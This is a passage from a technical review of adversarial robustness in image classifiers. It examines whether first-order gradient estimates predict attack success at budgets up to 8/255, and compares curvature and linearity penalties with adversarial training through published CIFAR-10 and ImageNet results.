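In these experiments, a gradient penalty gave nearly the same results as training on the matching one-step attack, as the first-order derivation predicts. Training with PGD also gave nearly the same results as one-step training, as it would if the loss were nearly linear. Most of the methods offered the same trade-off between clean accuracy and vulnerability. The cross-Lipschitz penalty did worse at high strengths, perhaps because it weights all pairs of classes equally, while the gradient of the loss gives most weight to the classes to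 which the network assigns high probability.

The L1 and L2 norms of the gradient were almost perfectly proportional across these networks, so penalising either one reduced both. The norms were apparently proportional because the gradients were spread out to a similar degree in every network, which need not be true of other networks.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested several attacks on ten networks trained with the L1 gradient penalty. For each attack, the measured vulnerability rose almost linearly with the gradient norm, although it varied considerably between attacks. They used one-step and iterative methods under both norms, and DeepFool, which repeatedly moves an image towards a linear approximation of the decision boundary.

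These results support the ranking claim more than the other claims. They support it for whole networks rather than individual images, because averages over a test set give little information about which images fail.

Within each training method, regularisation strength controls both the gradient norm and the vulnerability, so any other quantity that changes steadily with regularisation strength would also track vulnerability. Agreement between methods is therefore better evidence than the smoothness of any one curve, because a measure that tracked vulnerability by coincidence would be less likely to show the same relationship across different kinds of training.

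All the copies also shared an architecture. This matters because the loss gradient depends on the scale of the logits, so two networks with identical decision boundaries, and therefore identical true vulnerability, can have different gradient norms. Copies of one architecture with similar training will probably have logits on similar scales, but networks from different laboratories may not.

### Larger images, and images outside the training set

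The square-root law predicts that enlarging images makes a network more vulnerable, even though enlargement adds no information. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested this by enlarging CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256, copying each pixel into a block. They trained a separate eight-layer convolutional network for each combination of image size and PGD training strength. All the networks had the same number of parameters, and the filters for larger images had gaps between their inputs so that they covered the same part of the picture. They attacked the networks using PGD with a budget of 0.08 percent of the pixel range.

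Clean accuracy was the same at every image size. With ordinary training, the average gradient norm on test images grew in proportion to √d, as the theory predicts for untrained networks, and vulnerability grew with it. PGD training weakened the effect and removed it at high enough strengths, but clean accuracy began to fall at about the point where the effect was disappearing. The relation between gradient norm and vulnerability had the same slope at 32, 64 and 128 pixels and was slightly flatter at 256.

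Enlarging images by copying pixels is artificial, so a second test used photographs that were large to begin with. The dataset had about 80,000 ImageNet images of 256 by 256 pixels, with similar classes merged into 12, and the smaller sizes came from shrinking these images. Vulnerability depended on image size in essentially the same way as it did with copied pixels.

The same experiments show that the gradient can rank networks well while underestimating how much an attack raises the loss. For the 256-pixel CIFAR-10 networks, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues divided the average rise in loss under attack by the budget, which gives the average slope between the clean image and the attacked one. If the loss were linear, this slope would equal the gradient norm at the clean image. The gradient norm was on average about half the slope, so the first-order estimate of the rise in loss was too low by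 a factor of about two, even at a budget of 0.2 levels out of 255. Part of the error may come from the cross-entropy loss, which curves upward even for a linear classifier. The ratio was stable throughout training, so the gradient norm remained useful as a relative measure.

Gradients also behaved differently on training and test images. After about 50 passes through the training data, the average gradient norm on the training images fell steadily and stopped depending on image size, even without regularisation. On the test images, it rose and scaled with √d. Someone who measured gradients only on the training set would have concluded that the networks were becoming safer and that the square-root law no longer applied.

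Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that away from the training images, a network's gradients return to the large values they had before training. A simpler cause may also contribute. The loss gradient scales with the probability assigned to the wrong classes, so it shrinks towards zero on training images as that probability does, even if the logits remain as sensitive as before. It stays large on test images that the network misclassifies with high confidence. Since the comparison uses only the loss gradient, it can't separate the two explanations.

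The timing of the rise in vulnerability is consistent with confidence playing a role. With little or no PGD training, the error rate on the 256-pixel test images fell throughout training, but the cross-entropy loss began to rise after about 40 to 50 epochs. Vulnerability and gradient norms rose with the loss. Stopping training at the lowest test loss made the network clearly more robust but slightly less accurate.

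### How these budgets compare with 8/255

The main experiment's budget of 0.5 percent is about 1.3 levels on the 0 to 255 scale, and the image-size experiment's budget of 0.08 percent is about 0.2 levels. The standard CIFAR-10 budget is 6 times the first and 39 times the second.

The factor of 39 is somewhat misleading for the enlarged images. Under the square-root law, the same budget does 8 times as much first-order damage to an image with 8 times as many pixels per side. An attack of 0.2/255 at 256 pixels per side is therefore comparable to one of 1.6/255 at 32.

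| Experiment | Pixels per side | Budget (levels of 255) | Comparable budget at 32 pixels | 8/255 is larger by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training methods | 32 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 6 times |
| Image size, smallest | 32 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 39 times |
| Image size, largest | 256 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 5 times |

Even with this allowance, all the attacks stayed well below the standard budget of 8/255. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues chose small budgets to study changes that people can't see. That was reasonable for their purpose, but it leaves several questions open at the standard budget.

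The relation between gradient norm and attack success cannot keep the same shape at larger budgets, because vulnerability cannot exceed 100 percent. If an attack of 1.3/255 changes the label of a fifth of the images, proportional growth would put the rate at 8/255 above 100 percent. At 8/255 most networks with ordinary training will be near 100 percent, where differences between their gradient norms no longer matter. Only defended networks can be usefully ranked at that budget, and the experiments did not test whether they fall on one curve there.

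Curvature also matters more at larger budgets, so a loss that is nearly linear out to 1.3/255 may not be nearly linear six times further out. The close match between PGD training and one-step training might not hold at 8/255, where Mądry and colleagues' network was 10 points less accurate under PGD-20 than under FGSM.

The attacks were also weaker than current ones, even at the same budget. The experiments did not use the CW loss, and AutoAttack appeared only a year later. This may not matter much at 1.3/255, since the relation held for every attack tested, but at 8/255 the choice of attack can change which of two defences appears more robust.

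### Why one step is enough in random networks

Several theorems go further than the square-root law and prove that gradients lead to adversarial examples in networks with random weights. A random network hasn't learned anything, so these theorems define an adversarial example without a correct label, as a small change to the input that flips the sign of the network's single output.

Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, studied random ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. They proved that for most such networks and most inputs x, a change of L2 length about ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors, flips the sign of the network's output, where d is the input dimension. An attacker can find this change by gradient flow, the limit of taking very many, very small gradient steps.

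The proof, which does not assume a linear network, shows that the output at x is small and that the gradient norm stays above a fixed value everywhere nearby. An attacker who keeps following the gradient will therefore push the output through zero, even if the gradient turns along the way. The theorem explains why a first-order attack succeeds, but it doesn't justify extrapolating from the gradient at x alone.

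Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, supplied the stronger result for networks with one hidden layer. With inputs scaled to have length √d, three estimates hold with high probability:

- The output f(x) is of order 1.
- The length of its gradient is also of order 1.
- For smooth activation functions, the curvature in any direction is at most about 1/√d, again ignoring logarithmic factors.

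A step of length about 1 is therefore enough to cancel the output, and the gradient changes by only about 1/√d over that distance. The function is nearly linear up to the sign change, so a single gradient step can flip the sign. The result holds for smooth activations at any width that grows more slowly than exponentially in d. For ReLU, the hidden layer must also be somewhat wider than the input. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the one-step result to a broader class of activation functions.

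In simulations with one hidden layer, a single gradient step flipped the sign of the network's output for all 10,000 samples once the input dimension and the width both exceeded about 50. The required step size stayed roughly constant as the input dimension and width changed. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved the same way, but needed larger dimensions before every sample flipped.

Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, proved a one-step theorem for deeper networks, where the step is again about 1/√d of the input's length, multiplied by a constant that grows exponentially with the number of layers. If the number of layers grows fast enough with d, however, a random ReLU network computes an almost constant function, so there is no sign change to find. The proof also requires widths beyond those of any real network,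 because it raises a logarithm of the largest width to a power equal to 240 times the number of hidden layers. The simulations suggest that this is a limitation of the proof and that ordinary widths are enough.

A CIFAR-10 image whose colour values have a root mean square of 0.5 has an L2 length of 27.7. Dividing by √3072 gives 0.5, the distance an attack on a typical random network requires. This equals the usual L2 budget for CIFAR-10. The 8/255 budget allows a perturbation with an L2 length of up to 1.74, about 3.5 times the required distance. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the curvature estimate implies that the gradient changes by about 6 percent over a length of 1.74. First-order analysis should therefore be accurate for random two-layer networks even at 8/255.

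Bartlett and colleagues' theorems require only that the total change in the gradient be small compared with the gradient itself, so the attacked input can move to a different linear region. In a wide network, crossing a boundary between regions typically switches one unit among thousands, so a step can cross many boundaries while the gradient barely changes. This also helps answer an objection from *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, which presents the many linear regions crossed along the FGSM direction as falsifying the linear explanation. A high region count is a reason to check whether the function is close to linear, but it can't settle the question.

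Bubeck and colleagues describe their theorems, which apply to networks before training, as a theoretical confirmation of the linearity hypothesis. They also note that adversarially trained networks can resist single-step attacks but fail against multi-step ones, and that explaining this theoretically remains a challenge. Bartlett and colleagues likewise leave open whether trained networks keep the nearly linear behaviour of random ones. The gap between FGSM and PGD on Mądry and colleagues' network shows that at least some trained networks do not keep it at a budget of 8/255.

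Training can also create vulnerability. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) points out that properties of random networks may disappear after training, and studies trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer. It identifies settings in which gradient-based training leads to a network that small L2 changes to its input can fool, even though a robust network that fits the same training data exists.

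### The boundary-tilting objection

In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) argue that high dimension and linearity are not enough to explain adversarial examples. They agree that the attacker's effect on a linear score, w · δ, grows with the number of pixels, but point out that the score itself, w · x, grows too. If the weights and pixels keep the same distributions, the ratio between the two stays constant, so a larger image is no easier to attack.

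One experiment used linear support vector machines (SVMs), which separate two classes with the widest margin they can, to tell MNIST 3s from 7s. One SVM was trained on the original 28 by 28 pixel images and the other on images enlarged to 200 by 200, with a little noise added to both sets. Each had an error rate of 2.7 percent. To make the SVM misclassify 99 percent of test digits, the attacker needed an L2 change of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. Spread evenly, that is about 0.16 of the brightness range per pixel in both cases, even though the large images have 51 times as many pixels.

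They also constructed a problem on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Every image is 100 by 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half. The right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM learns to ignore the noise and give the pixels on the right equal weights. Following its gradient turns the right half grey and then the opposite colour, so by the time the classifier firmly assigns the other label, the image belongs to the other class. An L-infinity attacker would need a budget of about 127/255 to reach the boundary.

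Their alternative explanation is that the classifier's boundary is tilted. Images occupy only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, and they hardly vary in some directions. A classifier can tilt its boundary a long way towards such a direction without changing its labels on real images. The boundary then lies close to every image, so a small step in that direction crosses it.

In one of their examples, the data have variance 1 along one axis and 0.000001 along another. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the label of only 0.2 percent of the data but reduces the typical distance to the boundary to about a sixth. Neither a test set nor random noise would be likely to reveal the difference.

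Tanay and Griffin attribute the strongest adversarial examples to overfitting. With strong regularisation, a linear SVM approaches the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns each image to the class with the closer average image. They treat this classifier as the least vulnerable choice. With too little regularisation, the SVM tilts its boundary along directions of low variance to fit a few more training images.

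Whether the weights align with the images explains the disagreement about dimension. They did in the MNIST test, where the SVM's weights looked like the average 3 minus the average 7, and enlarging the images enlarged this pattern too. Most terms of w · x then have the same sign, so the score grows as fast as the attack's effect on it. With random weights, the terms of w · x mostly cancel, while the terms of the attack do not. Bartlett and colleagues start their proof from this cancellation, which makes the output of a random linear function in high dimension far smaller than the product of the gradient's length and the input's length.

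Trained networks probably fall somewhere between the two cases. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' experiment with enlarged CIFAR-10 images is close to a repeat of Tanay and Griffin's test with convolutional networks, and vulnerability did grow with image size. Strong PGD training removed the growth. Tanay and Griffin's SVM was also fairly strongly regularised, since they mention that less regularisation would have lowered the error rate. Both experiments are therefore consistent with the view that extra dimensions increase vulnerability only when training does not restrict how the weights use them.

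*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) describes a mechanism that could cause this without overfitting. If all the training images lie in a low-dimensional subspace, training changes the weights only within it. The parts of the weights that point out of the subspace keep their random starting values, and they give the network a gradient in directions where the data never vary. With a starting variance of 1/d² instead of the standard 1/d, this gradient is so small that an attacker would need a change about as large as the image itself. L2 regularisation has a similar effect because it shrinks the untrained parts a little at every step. The mechanism also fits Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' suggestion that networks revert to their initial gradients away from the training data.

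Boundary tilting is an objection to the linearity hypothesis as a cause of adversarial examples, but it is a much weaker objection to first-order prediction. A tilted linear boundary is still linear, so the margin and the gradient still give the exact distance to it. In the example with the 81-degree tilt, the weight vector must be about six times as long to keep the scores on real images nearly the same, and a measurement of the gradient will show this. Tanay and Griffin are right that dimension alone does not determine the gradient's size, or how it compares with the margin. The gradient and the margin both have to be measured on the trained network, and for a nonlinear network they describe only the region where the gradient stays roughly constant.

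## Does the linear approximation still hold at 8/255?

Whether the gradient at a clean image stays roughly constant out to 8/255 depends mainly on how the network was trained. It does not after ordinary training, but it comes fairly close after adversarial training against a multi-step attack.

### How the error grows with the budget

For a smooth loss, the first correction to the linear estimate is the second-order term of Taylor's expansion:

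L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

H is the Hessian, a 3,072 by 3,072 matrix of second derivatives. Each entry is the rate at which one component of the gradient changes as one colour value changes. Doubling δ doubles the linear term but quadruples the quadratic one, so the first-order estimate gets worse in relative terms as the budget grows.

Increasing the attack budget from 1.3/255, used in Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' main experiment, to 8/255 multiplies the linear term by 6.3 and the quadratic term by 39. If the quadratic term is 10 percent of the linear term at 1.3/255, it is about 63 percent at 8/255. The first-order estimate would then account for 91 percent of the rise in loss at the smaller budget, but only 61 percent at the larger one.

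The linear classifier in the earlier worked example follows this pattern. At a score of 3, the quadratic term is 7 percent of the linear term at 1.3/255 and 46 percent at 8/255. Including the quadratic term at 8/255 raises the predicted increase in loss from 0.046 to 0.067. The true increase is 0.074, and higher-order terms, which grow even faster, account for the remaining difference.

*Adversarial LassoNet* (2026) derives a limit on the linear approximation's error from an exact formula for the rise in loss. The rise equals the slope in the direction of the attack, averaged over the straight path from the clean image to the attacked one. A first-order analysis uses only the slope at the clean image. If the gradient changes by at most M per unit of L2 distance, the error is at most ½M‖δ‖₂², where δ is the change to the image. This limit is 1.5M when every colour value changes by 8/255, compared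 with 0.04M at 1.3/255.

### ReLU networks bend at kinks

The second-order argument does not carry over directly to ReLU networks, because their logits are piecewise linear in the input and have zero second derivative within each linear region. The loss still curves there, but only because cross-entropy is a nonlinear function of the logits. Its second-order term is half the variance of the logit changes across classes, with each class weighted by its predicted probability. When the network classifies an image confidently, one class has nearly all the probability, so this variance is close to zero. The Hessian at that image can therefore be tiny even if the slopes of the logits change sharply a short distance away.

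Along a straight path, a logit's slope stays constant until a unit switches on or off, then jumps. Each jump adds an error to the linear estimate equal to the size of the jump times the remaining distance. If the slope starts at 1 and jumps to 1.5 halfway along a path of length 1, the logit rises by 1.25 and the linear estimate is 0.25 too low.

When the slope changes in many small jumps, how fast the error grows depends on whether the jumps add up. If they are evenly spaced and all steepen the path, a longer path has proportionally more jumps and more distance left after each, so the error grows with ε², as it does for a smooth function. If their signs are random, the jumps partly cancel and the typical error grows only with ε^1.5. An error of 10 percent at 1.3/255 would then become 25 percent at 8/255, compared with 63 percent if every jump steepened the path. However, PGD does not follow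 a random path and can favour directions in which the slope increases.

### Curvature before and after adversarial training

For ReLU networks, a useful measure of curvature has to compare gradients some distance apart. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, estimated the Hessian's effect on a direction z as

Hz ≈ (∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)) / h

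With a very small h, this would give the exact Hessian and miss the kinks, but a larger h also picks up changes in the gradient between regions. They used these estimates to compute the Hessian's 3,072 eigenvalues, which are the curvatures along perpendicular directions, and averaged them over 100 test images.

They compared a ResNet-18 trained normally on CIFAR-10 with the same network after 20 more epochs of training on DeepFool examples. The normally trained network had a few very large eigenvalues, and most of the others were near zero. The extra training drastically reduced the large ones. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review of the field, attributes networks' resistance to random noise to the near-zero eigenvalues, because a random change lies mostly in directions where the loss is flat.

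Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also attacked both networks at 4/255, half the standard budget:

| Accuracy at 4/255 (percent) | FGSM | DeepFool | PGD-7 | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 38.0 | 11.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| After adversarial fine-tuning | 61.0 | 57.5 | 57.2 | 56.9 |

A single FGSM step leaves the ordinary network with 38 percent accuracy, although almost every image has an adversarial example within the budget. If the network's loss were linear, FGSM would do as well as PGD. Adversarial fine-tuning made the network harder to attack successfully and reduced the difference between the two attacks to 4 points.

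Less curvature also means that an attacker has to go further, if the gradient and the starting loss stay the same. Let c be the increase in loss needed to change the label in a two-class problem, let ‖g‖ be the L2 length of the gradient, and let ν be the largest eigenvalue of H. If the loss is quadratic, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues prove that the shortest successful change has an L2 length of at least

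(‖g‖/ν) × (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1)

When c and ‖g‖ are both 1, a first-order analysis gives a distance of 1. The formula gives lower limits of 0.73 for a curvature of 1, 0.50 for 4 and 0.36 for 10. These limits are the exact distances when the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature.

In practice, the average absolute cosine between the two directions was 0.43 before fine-tuning and 0.90 afterwards, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. The loss therefore tends to curve most in roughly the direction that a first-order attack takes. The correction is still small for the fine-tuned network because it has much less curvature.

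*Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks* (2020) gives a related theorem that uses the curvature of the margin instead of the loss. Two logits can both curve strongly without affecting the label, as long as they curve in the same way, because the label depends on the difference between them.

### Penalising curvature

The drop in curvature could be a by-product of adversarial training and contribute nothing to robustness. To test this, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained networks to have low curvature without showing them adversarial examples. Their method, CURE, adds a penalty on

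‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖²

where z is the FGSM direction scaled to an L2 length of 1. They chose this direction because penalising all 3,072 would be expensive and only a few have much curvature. Computing the penalty takes two backward passes, compared with around ten for adversarial training against a strong attack.

They set h to 1.5 and describe pixel values as running from 0 to 255. On that scale, the second gradient would be taken only 0.03 levels per colour value away from the first. On a 0 to 1 scale, it would be taken 6.9 levels away, close to the standard budget's limit of 8. The larger distance fits better with their stated aim of measuring how the gradient changes beyond the immediate neighbourhood of the image.

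After 20 epochs of fine-tuning with CURE, a ResNet-18 had 36.3 percent accuracy under PGD-20 at 8/255, compared with 0.0 percent after ordinary training and 43.7 percent after adversarial training. A WideResNet-28-10, which is deeper and much wider, had 41.4 percent, compared with the 45.8 percent that Mądry and colleagues reported for adversarial training. Clean accuracy on the two CURE networks was 81.2 and 83.1 percent, down from about 95 percent.

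Running PGD for 100 steps on the larger network lowered its robust accuracy only to 41.1 percent. SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs instead of computing them directly, lowered it to 44.5 percent. If the penalty had merely made the gradients useless to the attacker, SPSA would probably have done better than PGD.

CURE's success is good evidence that changing the shape of the loss around clean images can produce robustness at 8/255, but weaker evidence that curvature alone is responsible, because the penalty also affects the size of the gradient. With cross-entropy, the loss curves whenever the logits change relative to one another, unless the network assigns almost all the probability to one class. Training can therefore reduce the curvature by making the logits less sensitive to the pixels, which also shrinks the gradient.

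### A bound on the error of the linear estimate

An eigenvalue does not directly show how wrong a first-order estimate will be. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured the error itself. For a given change δ, they take the distance between the actual loss and the tangent's prediction, and then look for the largest such distance in the budget:

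γ = max over δ of |L(x + δ) − L(x) − g · δ|

It follows that, for every change within the budget,

|L(x + δ) − L(x)| ≤ |g · δ| + γ

The proof adds and subtracts g · δ, which splits the change in loss into the linear term and a deviation that by definition cannot exceed γ. It uses no second derivatives, so it also works for ReLU networks.

The largest possible linear term is ε‖g‖₁, so the worst rise in loss is at most ε‖g‖₁ + γ. This rise is also at least ε‖g‖₁ − γ, because the loss at the FGSM point is at most γ below the linear approximation. The first-order prediction of this rise is therefore wrong by at most γ.

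Nobody can compute γ exactly for a large network. Qin and colleagues estimated it by searching for the worst deviation with 50 steps of projected gradient ascent. They used the Adam optimiser, which adapts the size of each step, with a base step size of 0.1. The search can miss the worst deviation, so the estimate is a lower bound on γ. They tracked this estimate on CIFAR-10 training images at 8/255 while adversarially training WideResNet-28-10 networks, each against PGD with a different number of steps. The last column gives accuracy under their strongest attack.

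| PGD steps in training | Typical γ at 8/255 | Clean accuracy (percent) | Robust accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | around 10 | 84.42 | 0.00 |
| 2 | around 10 | 83.67 | 0.00 |
| 4 | around 0.1 | 87.70 | 45.91 |
| 8 | around 0.1 | 87.20 | 46.03 |
| 16 | around 0.1 | 86.78 | 46.14 |

The values of γ are accurate only to an order of magnitude, but they differ greatly. An error of 0.1 in the loss corresponds to an error of about 10 percent in the true class's probability, while an error of 10 corresponds to a factor of 22,000. Between two and four training steps, the networks went from strongly nonlinear and defenceless to nearly linear and fairly robust, and further steps changed neither linearity nor robustness much. Training against a weak attack can therefore make a network much less linear, sometimes suddenly.

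FGSM can miss adversarial examples even when γ is 0.1. A small error in the loss is enough to decide the label of an image near the decision boundary, and many test images lie near it after an attack of 8/255. Mądry and colleagues' network, trained with seven PGD steps, was 10 points less accurate under PGD-20 than under FGSM. The deviations in the table were also measured on training images, where the loss may be flatter than on other images.

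Qin and colleagues did not report γ for networks with ordinary training, so the best evidence for those networks is still the curvature measurements and the gap between FGSM and PGD at 4/255.

### Training for linearity

Qin and colleagues built a training penalty, the local linearity regulariser (LLR), from both parts of the bound. For each training image, LLR searches for the point where the loss departs furthest from its tangent, then penalises both the deviation and the size of the linear term |g · δ| at that point. The networks use softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, because the method requires a smooth loss.

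"Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization" compares LLR with three other methods at 8/255, with all four retrained using the same architecture (WideResNet-40-8) and activation function. TRADES, one of the other three, is a form of adversarial training that explicitly balances clean accuracy against robustness.

| Accuracy (percent) | Clean | 20 sign steps | Untargeted | Multi-targeted |
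|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.27 | 57.94 | 55.26 | 49.79 |
| CURE | 84.45 | 49.41 | 47.69 | 45.51 |
| TRADES | 88.11 | 53.03 | 51.65 | 50.53 |
| LLR | 86.28 | 56.44 | 54.95 | 52.81 |

The first attack takes 20 gradient-sign steps, each one tenth of the budget. The other two run Adam for 200 steps from each of 20 random starts. The untargeted attack uses the CW loss and shrinks its step size from 0.1 to 0.01 and then 0.001, which helps when gradients are erratic. The multi-targeted attack tries every wrong class in turn.

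Adversarial training ranks first under the first two attacks but third under the last. It drops 8 points between the weakest attack and the strongest, while LLR drops less than 4. One would expect this smaller drop if LLR made the loss more linear, but TRADES drops even less.

A comparison with very short searches isolates the effect better. Qin and colleagues trained two networks using two search steps, one with adversarial training and the other with only the deviation penalty. Under the multi-targeted attack, the first had 0 percent accuracy and the second 44.5 percent. On test images, the second network's deviations were about as small as those of a network adversarially trained with 20 steps. With a one-step search, however, the penalty gave only 1.6 percent robust accuracy, so the penalty also depends on a reasonably good search for the worst deviation.

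Penalising the deviation alone gave 49.38 percent on a WideResNet-28-8, against 51.13 percent with both parts of the penalty. It may seem odd that linearity is nearly sufficient, since a steep linear loss would be just as vulnerable as a steep curved one. The reason lies in the cross-entropy loss. Using a quadratic model of the loss, Qin and colleagues prove that

|g · δ| ≤ √(2(γ + e)/p)

where p is the probability of the true class and e is the error of the quadratic model. If e is negligible, p is 0.9 and γ is 0.1, the linear term is at most 0.47. A loss that is steep and also linear over the whole budget would violate this inequality at a confidently classified image. Making cross-entropy linear around such images therefore makes it fairly flat as well. The limit is looser for images to which the network gives a low probability of the correct answer.

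On ImageNet at 4/255, LLR with a two-step search kept 47.0 percent accuracy under the untargeted attack, against 39.7 percent for adversarial training with 30 steps, and took about a fifth of the training time. At 16/255, LLR kept 6.1 percent and adversarial training 6.3 percent, and LLR's clean accuracy was much lower. Qin and colleagues suspected that this budget was too large, since the attack could erase parts of objects and add faint new ones.

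### What later attacks found

Both methods held up reasonably well under AutoAttack. The best LLR network, at 52.84 percent, was the only model in Croce and Hein's evaluation whose published accuracy AutoAttack did not lower. The two CURE networks' accuracy fell from 41.4 to 38.5 percent and from 36.3 to 33.7 percent, which is close to the loss for Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network.

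CURE's robustness is therefore genuine, but lower than that of adversarial training. Its accuracy under attack also depends considerably on the training recipe. Qin and colleagues measured 37.57 percent on a published CURE network under their multi-targeted attack, and 45.43 percent when they used CURE to train a WideResNet-28-8 with softplus and a different learning-rate schedule.

LLR no longer looked exceptional in the AutoAttack evaluation. A network that Rice and colleagues trained adversarially, stopping before it overfitted, kept 53.42 percent accuracy in the same tests. Linearity at 8/255 seems to accompany robustness under several kinds of training, but penalizing nonlinearity directly does not clearly work better than well-run adversarial training.

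Rocamora and colleagues (2024) later proposed ELLE, a version of the penalty that takes less computation. *SORA* (2026) describes it as needing three forward passes and no search. ELLE picks two random points within the budget and a third on the line between them, then penalises the squared difference between the loss at the third point and the value interpolated from the other two. The difference is zero if the loss is linear. Because ELLE samples random points, it measures typical departures from linearity, whereas LLR searches for the worst one.

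### The curvature of the activation function

A network's activation functions also contribute to its curvature. For a network with one hidden layer, Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021), in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, point out that the input Hessian of the score is

W₁ᵀ diag(σ″(W₁x) ⊙ w₂) W₁

where W₁ and w₂ are the weights of the two layers, σ″ is the activation function's second derivative and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. For fixed weights, a larger σ″ gives a larger Hessian. They also found this in adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks, where activation functions with a higher maximum second derivative had larger top eigenvalues on test images.

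This did not yield a simple rule for robustness. The experiments used the Swish function, x · sigmoid(αx), which approaches ReLU as α grows and whose second derivative peaks at α/2. Under PGD-20 with five restarts at 8/255, raising α from 0.5 to 10 increased robust accuracy from 45.24 to 50.63 percent on test images and from 47.00 to 89.20 percent on training images. Low curvature nearly eliminated the gap between training and test accuracy, but mostly by lowering training accuracy.

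Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, looked for the peak second derivative that gives the best robustness. They used three families of smooth activation functions, based on softplus, Swish and a more complicated variant. A parameter α sets the peak second derivative, which is α/4, α/2 and α respectively. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for each family and each whole-number α from 1 to 50, using the adversarial training method DAJAT, and measured accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

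The curves for the three families differed when plotted against α but nearly coincided when plotted against the peak second derivative, up to a value of about 15. Robust accuracy rose until the peak second derivative reached about 4, was highest between 4 and 10, and then declined. Yu and colleagues found the same range with a WideResNet-28-10, with two other adversarial training methods, and on CIFAR-100.

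| Activation function | Peak second derivative | Clean accuracy (percent) | AutoAttack accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELU | 1.0 | 78.39 | 43.11 |
| Swish | 0.5 | 82.53 | 48.08 |
| ReLU | infinite | 85.23 | 51.37 |
| GELU | 0.798 | 84.88 | 51.69 |
| Softplus family | 7 | 86.65 | 54.57 |
| Swish family | 7 | 87.24 | 54.79 |
| Third family | 7 | 86.08 | 54.49 |

A gain of about 3 points over GELU, the best of the standard functions, is substantial under AutoAttack. Yu and colleagues trained only one network per setting, so the exact position of the peak is uncertain, but the agreement between the three families makes a chance gain unlikely. Singla and colleagues' best Swish network, with a peak second derivative of 5, also falls in the preferred range. Peak curvature is not the only factor, though, since ELU and GELU have similar peaks but differ by more than 8 points in robust accuracy.

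The optimum probably exists because α affects which functions training tends to find, not which functions the networks can represent. In each family, changing α is equivalent to multiplying the activation function's input by α and dividing its output by α. The weights before and after the activation function can make the same adjustment, so networks with different values of α can represent the same functions of the image.

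The study also gives no direct evidence about linearity at 8/255. Yu and colleagues explain their optimum by the Hessian of the loss with respect to the network's weights. The diagonal entries of this Hessian were smallest when the peak second derivative was between 4 and 10. They measured this on networks with ordinary training, although they wanted to explain the robustness of adversarially trained ones. A first-order prediction depends on the Hessian with respect to the pixels, which can behave differently. *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?* (2024) derives a case in which the weight curvature of the adversarial loss grows as the input gradient shrinks. It also reports that the top eigenvalues of the weight Hessian are larger in adversarially trained networks than in ordinary ones, whereas Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks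 have smaller pixel curvature.

### Where the predicted damage is too low, close or too high

Cross-entropy is a convex function of the logits, so it never falls below its tangent. If the logits are linear in the input throughout the budget, the actual increase in loss is therefore at least as large as the first-order estimate, apart from the effect of clipping pixels at pure black and white.

For networks with standard training, the first-order prediction of the rise in loss at 8/255 is usually too low, and it can be far too low for confidently classified images. If a two-class network gives the wrong class a probability of 0.001 and the attack can shift a linear score by 10, the first-order estimate of the rise in loss is 0.01. The actual rise is 3.1, more than 300 times as large. Predicting the change in the margin instead would avoid the error from the loss function's curvature, but not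 the error from nonlinear logits. The gap between FGSM and PGD-20 at 4/255 suggests that the error from nonlinear logits is also large.

The first-order prediction is closest for networks trained against PGD with four or more steps, or with a penalty such as LLR. Where the loss deviates from linear by about 0.1, the prediction is roughly right on many images, but it tends to be too low because the loss is convex.

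Adversarial training with only one or two steps can make the prediction useless. A deviation of 10 could mean the estimate is much too high or much too low, although a robust accuracy of zero makes an underestimate much more likely.

An overestimate requires logits that rise steeply near the clean image and then level off or fall. This can happen on individual images, but neither Qin and colleagues nor Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report a type of network in which it is typical. Neither group compared ε‖g‖₁ with the worst rise in loss for each image at 8/255, a comparison that would show how common such cases are.

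## Does training for small gradients make a network robust?

Researchers can test whether large gradients cause vulnerability by training a network with a penalty on its gradients at clean images, without showing it any attacked images. If large gradients do cause vulnerability, attacks on this network should succeed less often than attacks on one trained without the penalty.

Training for small gradients makes a network much more robust. On ImageNet at 4/255, a gradient penalty has raised accuracy under AutoAttack from zero to more than 50 percent, within 5 points of adversarial training. There is less evidence on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The penalty also changes other properties of the network besides its gradient at the clean image.

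### Double backpropagation

The penalised objective adds the size of the input gradient g to the loss:

L(x) + λ‖g‖

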